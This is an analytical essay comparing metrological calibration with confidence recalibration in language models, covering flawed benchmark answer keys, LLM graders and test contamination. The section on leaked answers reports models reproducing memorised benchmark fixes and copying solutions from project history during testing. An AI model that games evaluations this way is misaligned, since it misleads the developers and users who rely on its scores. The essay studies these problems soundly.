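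A laboratory can also have a bad standard, such as a reference thermometer that reads 0.3 degrees too high. Metrology is distinctive in how its practitioners handle a standard they know to be imperfect. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes the atomic clocks that serve as primary standards for the second. More than a dozen are in operation, and they tick at slightly different rates because the definition assumes a caesium atom free of outside influences, which no laboratory can provide. Staff estimate how far each clock departs from the definition, for example by varying the density of the atoms and predicting the frequency at zero density. When they calibrate a lesser clock against a primary one, they account for the primary clock's estimated bias and uncertainty, so the lesser clock doesn't inherit the bias.

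Tal contrasts this with a "label-matching" conception of accuracy in machine learning, under which a model is fully accurate if and only if it reproduces every label in the test set. A developer could follow the clockmakers instead. If an audit showed that a tenth of the answer key was wrong, and that the model's errors were unrelated to the key's, the developer could correct a measured accuracy of 81% to 90%. Recalibration allows this, but the auditor would need a more trustworthy reference than the key and a record of having used it.

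### A correct key to a different question

An answer key can be free of errors and still mislead. Tal's main example is from 1995, when a team including the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained programs to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The team used records of who had died, and there was no reason to think the deaths had been miscounted. One program inferred that asthma lowers the risk of dying, probably because doctors treated asthmatics more aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died.

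If such a program gives asthmatics a 5% risk of death and 5% of them die, it is perfectly calibrated. But a doctor deciding whom to admit needs the risk if everyone received the same care, which for asthmatics might be 15%. No hospital record contains that figure, so recalibrating on more records would only confirm the 5%. Tal calls the gap between what the labels record and what the decision-maker wants to know "target specification bias". The pharmacist faces a small version of the problem when a customer has left the eye drops on a sunny windowsill, because the key gives the period for a bottle stored as the leaflet directs.

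Metrologists expect this sort of gap. In the vocabulary, the "measurand" is the quantity that somebody intends to measure, and Tal stresses that defining it is a separate task from building something that approximates it. He sees measurement and machine learning as similar in that both use reliable data to establish a relation between inputs and outputs, then apply that relation to new cases. He also lists differences, including that a machine-learning model is a model of the data and not of the measurement process. He claims only that machine-learning researchers can learn from metrology, not that the two fields do the same thing.

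Mussgnug, whose argument *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) summarises, is more critical. He holds that data scientists often take a measurement problem, such as how poor a district is, and recast it as predicting a given measurement of poverty from satellite images. They can then judge the program by how well it predicts, without asking whether the original measurement captured poverty. *Measurement as Bricolage* supports him, finding that many prediction tasks data scientists pursue are really measurement problems.

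Confidence calibration fits this description quite well. A recalibrated confidence of 80% is a prediction about whether the grader will mark the answer correct, and the developer can make that prediction accurate without asking whether the grader's marks are right. A defender can reply that some things are matters for prediction. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain isn't disguising a measurement, since tomorrow it will either rain or not and anyone can see which. This defence works for questions with a plain answer that anyone can look up, but it weakens the more the grader's judgement determines what "correct" means.

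### Correcting the percentage and correcting the answer

Calibration corrected the nurse's thermometer reading from 38.35 to 38.50, whereas recalibration leaves the model's answer of "four weeks" unchanged. Someone who thinks recalibration is a metrological calibration can reply that this objection picks the wrong measurand. On that view, the developer is measuring the model's chance of being right, not how long eye drops keep. The indication is the raw 90%, which recalibration does correct.

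This answer is consistent, but it makes the measurand strange. "Four weeks" is either right or wrong, and the 80% is a property of the collection of answers that received the same raw confidence, whereas a temperature is a property of the individual patient. Another developer who collected different questions would find a different value without either developer having made a mistake.

Recalibration can change the answer itself when the possible answers form a short, fixed list with a probability for each. Suppose a program like Bilson and colleagues' heartbeat detector gives a recording a probability of 0.45 for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and 0.55 for a normal one, and so reports it as normal. If 60% of graded recordings with a raw 0.45 for fibrillation were fibrillation, the corrected probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the report changes to fibrillation. When a language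 model attaches one percentage to one piece of free text, there is no alternative answer to switch to.

The full list of probabilities that Bilson and colleagues propose also shows how confidence differs from uncertainty. They compare two six-class classifiers that both have a confidence of 0.5 in the most likely class. The first spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly over the other five classes, while the second puts 0.46 on one of them. Their entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is 0.84 for the first and 0.50 for the second on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference would matter to a pharmacist too. If nearly all the probability lies on "four weeks" and "six weeks", she can discard the bottle at four weeks and be almost certainly safe, but she can't rely on that if she knows only that the most likely answer has a probability of 50%.

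Recalibrating a language model is more like correcting a laboratory's stated margins of error than like calibrating an instrument. A laboratory might learn from many comparisons with other laboratories that its 95% margins contained the agreed value only 80% of the time. It would then widen the margins and leave its measured values alone. A developer does roughly the same to an overconfident model, lowering its confidence without changing its answers.

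Some scientists already use "calibration" for this kind of check. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), a computational chemistry paper, uses the word for validating the uncertainties that accompany predictions, and warns that the three most popular checks miss some of what a user should require. Metrologists have begun to use the word this way too. *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (2026) came from a project that received funding from the European Partnership on Metrology and included Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

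### From the test to the next question

The thermometer's calibration curve was valid for indications between 36.80 and 39.90, so if the display shows 8.10, the nurse can see that the reading is outside that range. A language model's confidence of 90% looks the same whether or not the question resembles those in the calibration test.

Suppose 30 of the 50 answers at 0.9 were about how to store medicines, and the model got 29 of them right. The other 20 were about doses for children, and it got 11 right. The model was right on 40 out of 50 overall, so the developer corrects 0.9 to 0.8. But 0.8 is too low for storage, where the rate was 0.97, and much too high for children's doses, where it was 0.55. The pharmacist always knows which kind of question she is asking, so 0.8 is not a fair probability for her, though it would be for somebody who didn't know.

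A thermometer could have the same defect. Suppose one reads half a degree high on children and half a degree low on adults, in a ward with equal numbers of each. Its average error is zero, and the true temperatures of the patients it reads at 38.0 might well average 38.0. A metrologist would still not pass it as accurate. Any one reading may be off by half a degree, so the margin has to be at least that wide until somebody notices the pattern and issues separate corrections for children and adults. The margin shows the user how far a single reading can stray, but a confidence has no such margin, so 0.8 looks the same whether the success rate is near 0.8 for every kind of question or ranges from 0.55 to 0.97 across them.

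A deeper difference is that a model can be perfectly calibrated by machine learning's definition while giving every answer the same confidence. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) calls models "trivially calibrated" when their confidence is always their accuracy on the test. The equivalent thermometer is stuck at 38.0. It shows the same reading in a 37-degree bath and a 40-degree bath, so no rule can recover the temperature from the display, and the laboratory rejects it.

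The two definitions disagree because the two calculations run in opposite directions. The technician chooses a temperature, sees what the thermometer shows, and then inverts the relation. The developer gathers all the answers with a certain confidence and counts how many were right. That count always gives a figure, even when the confidence never moves, but the figure depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model states 90% on 80% of the questions it gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. On a test where it gets half the questions right, the share correct at 90% is

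0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

On a harder test where it gets a fifth of them right, the share is

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.40

The model responds to its own right and wrong answers exactly as before, yet the proper correction for 90% confidence has dropped from 73% to 40%. The nurse's curve depends only slightly on how many patients on the ward have a fever. A high reading on a ward of healthy people is a little more likely to be a fluke, but the thermometer's scatter of 0.03 degrees is so small compared with the spread of patients' temperatures that nobody needs to allow for this. A language model's confidence is a much noisier signal, so its correction depends heavily on the mix of questions.

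A traceable thermometer can also be useless, for example if its result is 38 ± 3 °C, but its user can see the problem in that one result. If a language model attaches 73% to every answer, a single answer looks as informative as one from a model whose confidence varies, and the pharmacist would have to see several before she noticed that the number never changed.

Bilson and colleagues' land-cover classifier shows how quickly a relation can go out of date. They fitted it to a tenth of the pixels in an image taken on 1 June 2020, and it misclassified 1.2% of the rest. On an image of the same square taken on 1 June 2021, it misclassified 5.7%. The Brier score of its probabilities, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always using each class's overall share of the pixels as its probability, rose from 0.03 to 0.15. These pixels had a stable class and a confident label, so the rest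 of the square may well have been harder to classify.

Instruments drift too, so hospitals check them in a bath every month. A developer can grade a fresh sample of the pharmacy's own questions every month and refit the correction, separately for storage and for children's doses if there are enough questions about each. Unlike a single recalibration on a public benchmark, this answers much of the objection about the next question, as long as users' questions don't change faster than someone can grade them.

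### Probability and doubt

A metrologist delivers a probability along with a value, so confidence calibration is not different merely because a developer delivers only a probability. The nurse's 38.50 ± 0.11 °C holds at roughly 95% confidence, and no single reading can show that 95% was the right figure. Some of the inputs to such a margin are matters of judgement, such as an allowance for drift based on a technician's experience. *What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard guide to uncertainty already allows evaluations based on a "degree of belief".

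Metrologists disagree about what uncertainty is. The current vocabulary defines it as a non-negative parameter that describes the dispersion of the values attributed to the measurand. A proposed replacement, "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", did not get into the draft fourth edition. In *Measurement uncertainty*, his slides for the July 2025 webinar, Bich (2025) argued for the change because the current wording is too easy to confuse with standard uncertainty, which is only one way of expressing uncertainty, and because modern measurements may involve Bayesian inference or AI, which call for a more general definition. According to a note to the proposal in JCGM's background paper, a probability distribution over the possible values can describe uncertainty fully.

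Mari and colleagues, who belong to the vocabulary's working group but wrote in their own names, object that the new definition would turn uncertainty from a mathematical entity into a psychological one. They ask whether any metrologist would want an uncertainty budget that lists doubts instead of standard deviations. They also object to tying uncertainty to a single true value that nobody can know, since most things people measure every day are not defined precisely enough to have one. They would rather broaden the old definition, for example to any mathematical entity that conveys information about doubt over the measured value.

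Agreement had seemed closer before the webinar, when the background paper reported that the two working groups had reached a consensus on "doubt". According to JCGM's minutes from January 2026, many members of the vocabulary group thought the webinar had not presented all sides evenly.

The outcome affects whether a model's 90% could count as an uncertainty. Under the current wording it can't, because "four weeks, 90%" describes no dispersion of quantity values. Under "doubt" it would be hard to exclude, if one accepts that answering a question is a kind of measurement. Mari and colleagues' broader wording might also admit it, since a probability is a mathematical entity that conveys information about doubt. However, neither camp requires a stated uncertainty to match a long-run frequency, which is all that confidence calibration requires. Adopting "doubt" would therefore make the model's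 90% resemble the nurse's margin without making recalibration resemble the work in the baths.

The nurse's margin comes from an uncertainty budget with separate entries for the reference, the bath, the scatter and the drift. If readings start to fall outside the margin, a technician can check the entries and find the one that was too small. The model's 90% comes from a count of answers marked correct. If it stops matching the share of correct answers, the developer can fit a new rule, but the old rule doesn't show what went wrong.

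### The two practices side by side

Recalibration can reasonably be called calibration in the metrologist's sense when the developer names the model version, the kind of questions and the grader, and gives a margin that covers both grading errors and sampling variation. The instrument being calibrated is an unusual one, which indicates how often a particular model satisfies a particular grader on a particular kind of question. Without that information, recalibration still resembles a calibration but lacks what other people need to rely on it. Both fields could help to supply what is missing. A November 2025 workshop held by JCGM's uncertainty working group concluded, among other things, that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology, and that metrological principles could help to assure the quality of AI data and results.

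| | Calibrating an instrument | Recalibrating a model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Indications with the values of standards, each with an uncertainty | Raw confidence with the share of answers that a grader marks correct |
| Corrects | The reading, from 38.35 to 38.50 °C | The percentage, from 90% to 80%, while a free-text answer stays as it was |
| Documents | The instrument, date, conditions, corrections, uncertainties and source of traceability | Whatever the developer chooses to report, ideally the model version, questions, grader, fitted rule and margin |
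| Warrants | The next result probably lies within the stated margin, if the instrument is undamaged and the conditions are similar | Over many similar questions, the grader will mark about the stated share of answers correct |

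## Answer keys and graders in the place of the reference standard

A recalibrated confidence is only as good as the grader's marks. For questions with a right answer, the grader usually works from an answer key. A key that gives "four weeks" for the eye drops does much the same job as NIST's vitamin D material for a hospital analyser. In both cases someone puts a known item through the system and compares the output with the value on file. But the makers of keys tell their users much less than the makers of reference materials do.

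| | Certified reference material | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned value | 28.8 nanograms of a form of vitamin D per millilitre | "Four weeks" |
| Uncertainty | On the certificate, beside the value | Usually none, so every entry counts as certainly right |
| Stability | The producer checks that the value holds under proper storage | The text stays the same, but facts change and models may meet the answers in training |
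| Documentation | A certificate with a statement of traceability | Sometimes a worked solution, seldom a record of who checked it and against what |
| Expiry | A date after which the laboratory must stop using the material | None, so people go on using the key until they lose confidence in it |

### Who checked the keys

Several well-known hard tests contain many faulty items, perhaps partly because of how people build them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 expert questions with short or multiple-choice answers for *Humanity's Last Exam*. They tried each proposed question on leading language models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers gave feedback on the remaining questions, which organisers and experts then approved.

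A filter that removes questions models answer correctly will almost always keep a question whose official answer is wrong, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the sound questions. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 190. If the models never give the wrong official answers, all 50 bad questions remain, and their share rises from 5% to 21%. The reviewers would then have to catch them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

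The measured error rate of an answer key depends on who checks it and how they count errors. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to compare the official answers to the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with peer-reviewed papers. The papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the rest depended on interpretation. The benchmark's organisers later checked a health-focused subset and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% under a different rule for counting disagreement between experts.

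In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers weighed the evidence. They accepted 668 items unchanged. For items that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and internal experts settled the final version, which produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remained uncertain, for example because the experts disagreed or nobody available had the right knowledge. Each uncertain item is labelled with the source of the doubt and the expertise that could resolve it, which is about as close as an answer key has come to the uncertainty stated on a calibration certificate.

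The 1,143 revisions don't mean that 46% of the answers were wrong, because ten of the 19 kinds of defect that Zhai and colleagues list concern only the worked solution. Many of the repairs did affect scores. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been faulty. But the team works at Alibaba, which develops language models, and the models' attempts were part of the evidence for the revisions. If reviewers favoured an answer that several models gave, those models would score higher whether or not the new answer was right. The team says model outputs were auxiliary evidence and experts made the decisions.

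FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days, with an answer key that outsiders mostly cannot see. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, has each model submit a short program that returns its answer, and gives one point if the answer is correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The human review found errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of the original 350. It doesn't specify what the reviewers checked each answer against, though for a mathematics problem that would ordinarily be a fresh derivation.

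Like NIST with its cast-iron certificate, Epoch AI issued a new version and kept the old one available. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models mostly unchanged. If so, the errors in the old key affected estimates of how good the models were more than judgments of which was best.

### Tests that reject good work

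For programming tasks, the grader often runs tests on the model's code. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, the model writes a fix for a reported bug in an open-source project, and the grader runs tests that come largely from the project's own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 such problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviews 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions,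 so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't request. For example, one description asked for one bug fix, but the tests checked for three.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed even if the 362 that OpenAI did not audit are all sound. Some of those may be flawed too, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model had often failed. Such an audit can reveal tests that reject good fixes, but it will mostly miss tests that accept bad ones.

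OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents that could run the code judged 200 of these broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of all tasks. OpenAI settled on about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's account of auditing the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The estimates are closer than they look, because OpenAI's engineers also counted tests that were too lax, which don't make a task unsolvable. The engineers gave lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and without those tasks their share falls to about 25%.

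The engineers' count also casts doubt on the high scores. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes came on broken tasks. Some of the models' fixes may have been incomplete, but the tests were too lax to catch it. Others may have met an unstated requirement by luck, or because the model had already seen the original fix.

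### What a wrong key does to confidence

A key that is wrong on one item in ten can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, as an earlier example showed, and a better key still does some damage. With errors on 5% of the items, unrelated to the model's own mistakes and never matching them, the grader marks

0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

of the answers given with 0.9 confidence correct, and recalibration fits the key's errors by lowering the 0.9 to 0.855. On the same key, a model that was always right and always certain would end up stating 95%.

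If the model had instead copied all of the key's wrong answers, half of its mistakes would count as correct and its score would be 0.95. So a key with 5% errors can give this model a score anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, depending on how the model's mistakes overlap with the key's.

Bad answer keys probably explain less than half of the overconfidence measured on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of 0.46 on the exam. Zhai and colleagues found average accuracy gains of up to ten points on corrected items. If Claude's accuracy rose by ten points and its stated confidence stayed the same, its calibration error would still be about 0.36.

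The same team found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or answer, so an auditor might start with the items on which a confident model was marked wrong. This would find errors quickly, but it would favour the model used in the search, because the auditor would correct the errors that had lowered its score and overlook those that had raised it.

A fairer check audits items chosen at random. Suppose an auditor compares the key for 100 random items from a 1,000-question test with better sources and finds five errors. Dividing 0.855 by 0.95, the share of audited items with a correct key, restores the figure of 0.90. Sampling the 100 audited items adds a standard uncertainty of 0.021, and sampling the 1,000 questions adds 0.012, which combine to 0.024. The developer can then report 0.90 ± 0.05. Without the audit, the developer would have reported 0.855 ±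 0.02, a narrower range that excludes the true value.

### Model graders as transfer standards

A program that compares text exactly would mark "28 days" wrong if the key has "four weeks". People can see that the two match, but they can't read a million answers, so researchers often use a language model as the grader. Its role resembles that of a transfer standard, a device that metrologists use to carry a value from a better standard to places where the better standard isn't available. For a model grader, the better standard is a set of human labels. People and the model grade the same sample of answers, and comparing their grades shows how often the model accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

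Two rates describe those errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and it passes 65% of some model's answers. The 65% includes wrong answers that slipped through and leaves out some correct ones. In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a formula for the same problem in medicine, where a doctor wants to know how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

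true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. As a check, if 60% of the answers are correct, the correct answers that pass make up 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 of the total and the wrong answers that pass make up 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, which add up to 0.65.

The grader's errors distort calibration differently at different levels of confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, this grader passes 87.5% of the answers to which the model gives 90% confidence and 42.5% of those to which it gives 30%. The model therefore looks slightly overconfident above 80% and underconfident below it, badly so at low confidence. A developer who recalibrates the model on these verdicts would raise its confidence in its worst answers, the ones the pharmacist most needs to check in the leaflet. Applying the formula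 separately at each level of confidence removes the distortion, as long as the grader's two rates are the same at every level.

The corrected figure needs a margin of uncertainty. Suppose people labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate the two rates, and the grader marked 1,000 answers in all. The standard uncertainty is 0.017 from the sensitivity, 0.021 from the specificity and 0.020 from the sample of 1,000 answers. These combine to 0.034, so with a margin of two standard uncertainties the result is 0.60 ± 0.07. Having the grader mark 10,000 answers would narrow the margin only to about 0.06, because the uncertainty in the two rates would stay the same.

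### When the correction fails

The denominator in the formula measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.75 in the example, and it would be 0 for a grader that tossed a coin. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the correction divides any error in the two rates by this number, so with a poor grader it can make the estimate less accurate.

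Fiedler's main concern is that researchers measure a grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for other models. Suppose the grader above has a specificity of 0.80 on model A, which is right 60% of the time. Model B is right 55% of the time, but its wrong answers are more plausible, and the grader passes 40% of them, so it passes 70% of B's answers overall. Correcting B's score with A's error rates gives 67%, which makes B appear seven points better than A even though it is worse. Similarly, the hospital thermometer's correction from the water bath was no longer accurate in the air of an incubator.

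Fiedler observed this when testing two graders on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and biology, answered by two small open-weight models. In biology, the denominator for the grader Mistral Large was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Reusing one model's labels for both led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the less accurate model was better. A researcher can guard against this by labelling some answers from every model being compared, but this restores much of the labelling work that the shortcut avoids.

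Another correction, prediction-powered inference, also uses a human-labelled sample. In its simplest form, it subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from the grader's average over all the answers. If people pass 60 of 100 answers, the grader passes 66 of the same 100, and the grader passes 65% of all the answers, the estimate is 65 − 6 = 59%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method held up better with poor graders than the Rogan–Gladen formula did.

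Researchers often skip correction because their grader agrees well with people. But in simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that random scatter in a grader's scores makes its bias harder to detect. If a grader consistently scores one system's answers slightly too high and its scores have little other scatter, a statistical test will report the bias as a real difference between the systems.

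Human labels also contain errors. The chain from model to grader to labeller ends with the labeller unless somebody checks the labels against something better, such as the leaflet for the eye drops.

### The same request on another day

A transfer standard has to give the same result before and after it is transported. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to use language models to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They set minimum levels of repeatability in advance, which the graders never reached. When the graders ranked the same candidate solutions twice within one session, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 (1 means an identical order), against a required 0.90. In a second campaign, identical requests sent a day later gave an agreement of 0.78, against a required 0.99. All the requests had arrived and the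 recorded settings had not changed, so the problem was not visible in the logs.

The instability looks more like scatter than drift. Agreement was 0.805 between repeats on the same day and 0.800 between repeats on different days. A likely cause is that companies process many customers' requests in batches on shared servers, and the numerical results vary slightly with batch size, which can change a close decision. Software designed to prevent this helped on the researchers' own server when it was lightly loaded, but under a heavy load the disagreement rose more than eightfold.

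Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task was a worst case, because the candidates differed by far less than the graders' noise. Ranking ten near-ties is also much harder than deciding whether "28 days" matches "four weeks", so verdicts on short factual answers should be steadier. Graders may drift as well as scatter, since providers sometimes change what runs behind a fixed model name. An evaluator could adapt the hospital's monthly check in the 37-degree bath by keeping a few hundred human-labelled answers and having the grader mark them again before and after each large batch.

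### Leaked answers

A thermometer with a chip that detected the laboratory's water bath and displayed 37.00 whenever it was there would get a perfect calibration certificate but be useless on the ward. Similarly, if a language model's training data included the test questions and their answers, a high score may not show how well it answers other questions.

OpenAI found signs of this in all the leading models it probed on SWE-bench Verified. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmers' fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's identifier. A leak can also help a model pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem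 statement doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included that name and the software version that introduced it.

Recalibrating on leaked test questions can leave a model overconfident on new ones. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, 30% of the test questions have leaked, and the model gets all of those right but only 80% of the others. Its accuracy on the test is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, so the developer lowers its stated confidence to 86%. The pharmacist's questions are new, so its confidence on them should be 80%.

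Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for indirect evidence. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model pass each question on as fully as possible to another copy, which answered from that message alone. In a second condition, several copies each deleted part of the question, rewrote it and added irrelevant material, and a final copy answered from their combined messages. Several models often did better with the damaged versions, although damaging a question shouldn't help. Song and colleagues think the fragments together triggered a memorised answer. But several damaged versions may contain the whole question between them, and a model that rewrites a question may work out part of the answer on the way. The test also had only 100 questions, so a score near 80% could move by four points by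 chance.

Answers can also leak during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

Keeping questions secret protects against leaks but makes checking harder. Phan and colleagues hold back a private set of questions to test whether models have memorised the public ones. Epoch AI publishes only 12 FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. Outsiders could audit Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro because the questions were public, whereas FrontierMath's users had to wait for its owner to find the errors. Mass standards don't have this problem, because publishing a weight's value doesn't affect a balance's reading.

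### Records for each item

Most published results consist of one percentage per model, so a reader can't tell which questions the model missed or whether the answer key was wrong on those. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every question with the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

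Such records would serve some of the purposes of a calibration certificate. If strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, the question or its key is worth rechecking. When somebody corrects a key, anyone with the saved responses can recompute the old scores without running the models again, unless the question itself has changed. Existing records have large gaps. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's published grid of results for 19 models on 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, only 39% of the cells contain a result. Publishing more questions also makes leaks more likely. The paper treats this risk as manageable compared with the harm of relying on poorly checked results.

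The records should also cover version changes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint product of the model, the benchmark version, the instructions, the computing budget, the grader and the date. Much as laboratories compare a new WHO reference preparation with the old one, Costa compared two versions of a test that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, using seven systems that had results on both. A doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so no fixed factor would convert results between them. The sample was small, however, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a fixed factor would take about 31 systems.

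### Proofs, events and running code

Some references depend much less on a grader's opinion. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. It needs no answer key and gives the same result every time. But it can't establish that the formal statement expresses the intended question. Lean defines division by zero as zero, for example, so it accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. A careless translation may produce a statement that is easier than the original problem, and proving it would leave the original unsolved. A person therefore still has to read the statement, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof. Proof checkers also cover only what people can write in formal language, so they can't check something like advice about eye drops.

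If a model forecasts an event before it happens, the outcome is a reference that nobody could have leaked. Meteorologists have long checked their rain forecasts this way. The weak point is the rule for deciding what happened. For a question such as "Will the manufacturer change the leaflet by 31 December?", the writer has to say in advance what counts as a change, including whether a corrected spelling mistake does, and which source will settle it. Outcomes also take time, and by the time a few hundred questions have answers, the developer may have replaced the model. The outcomes may not be independent either. Fifty forecasts about the same flu season could all fail for one reason, and would then provide little more evidence about calibration than a handful would.

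Running the code checks what a program does, not how it looks to a grader, but only for the inputs in the tests. Suppose a model has to write a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the tests try 0 and 100 degrees. A program that returns 32 and 212 for those inputs and nonsense for all others will pass. The technician with two water baths had the same problem, since a straight line fits any two points. In both cases the remedy is to test another point. A test at 38.5 degrees would expose the faulty program, as long as the model could not have known that value would be tested.

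## What could serve as a reference for open-ended answers

A tester can give a program an input of 38.5 degrees and compare the output with a known figure, but many questions people ask language models have no such figure to compare against. Suppose a man of 58 asks a model what to do about a cough that has lasted six weeks, and gets a three-paragraph reply. According to the first paragraph, most coughs clear within three or four weeks, and longer ones often come from asthma, acid reflux or smoking. The second recommends honey, warm drinks and up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day for a sore chest. The third advises him to see a doctor, urgently if he coughs up blood or struggles to breathe.

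People can judge at least four things about this reply. The first is whether its factual claims are true, and anyone can look up the 4-gram limit, the usual maximum for adults. The second is whether it omits anything. It does not mention that ACE inhibitors, a common kind of blood-pressure tablet, can cause a dry cough, but calling this an omission requires a view of what such a reply should contain. The third is whether it suits the man. If he takes an ACE inhibitor, that was the information he most needed, but his question does not show whether he does. The fourth is whether the tone reassures or frightens him, which he can judge better than a doctor can.

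Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, distinguish an annotator, who labels test questions before any model answers them, from an evaluator, who judges the answers afterwards. For the eye drops, an annotator can write down "four weeks" in advance. For the cough, the possible replies are endless, so an evaluator has to judge each one and needs something to judge it by.

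### The argument that no standard exists

One can argue that nothing suitable is available:

- A reference standard needs a fixed property, a stable assigned value, a stated uncertainty and acceptance by the community that relies on it.
- Open-ended answers have none of these.
- So no reference standard exists for open-ended answers.

The first premise combines roughly what NIST requires of its own reference materials with community acceptance, which Possolo and colleagues expect of a reference for a nominal property such as species. A reference can meet each of these requirements to a greater or lesser degree. Certificates expire, and the uncertainty for the ginkgo powder is given as a verbal grade, so it would be unfair to demand more of a reference for medical advice.

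The second premise is weaker, because a patient's blood sample also reaches the laboratory without an assigned value or an uncertainty. Those belong to the reference material, and open-ended answers could be treated the same way if somebody could make a reference with an assigned value and uncertainty for some property of them. "Quality" is a poor candidate for that property because it mixes facts, omissions, suitability and tone. "States a safe limit for paracetamol" is a much better one. The argument therefore counts strongly against a single standard for whole answers but only weakly against standards for particular aspects of them.

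### Checking claims against sources

An evaluator can split the reply into separate claims and look each one up. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a simplified version of SAFE, in which a language model extracts the claims, turns each into a search query and decides whether the results support it. To know where the errors were, they had one model answer health questions and another insert a single medical error into each answer. With such an error, the cough reply might recommend up to 8 grams of paracetamol a day, with every other word unchanged.

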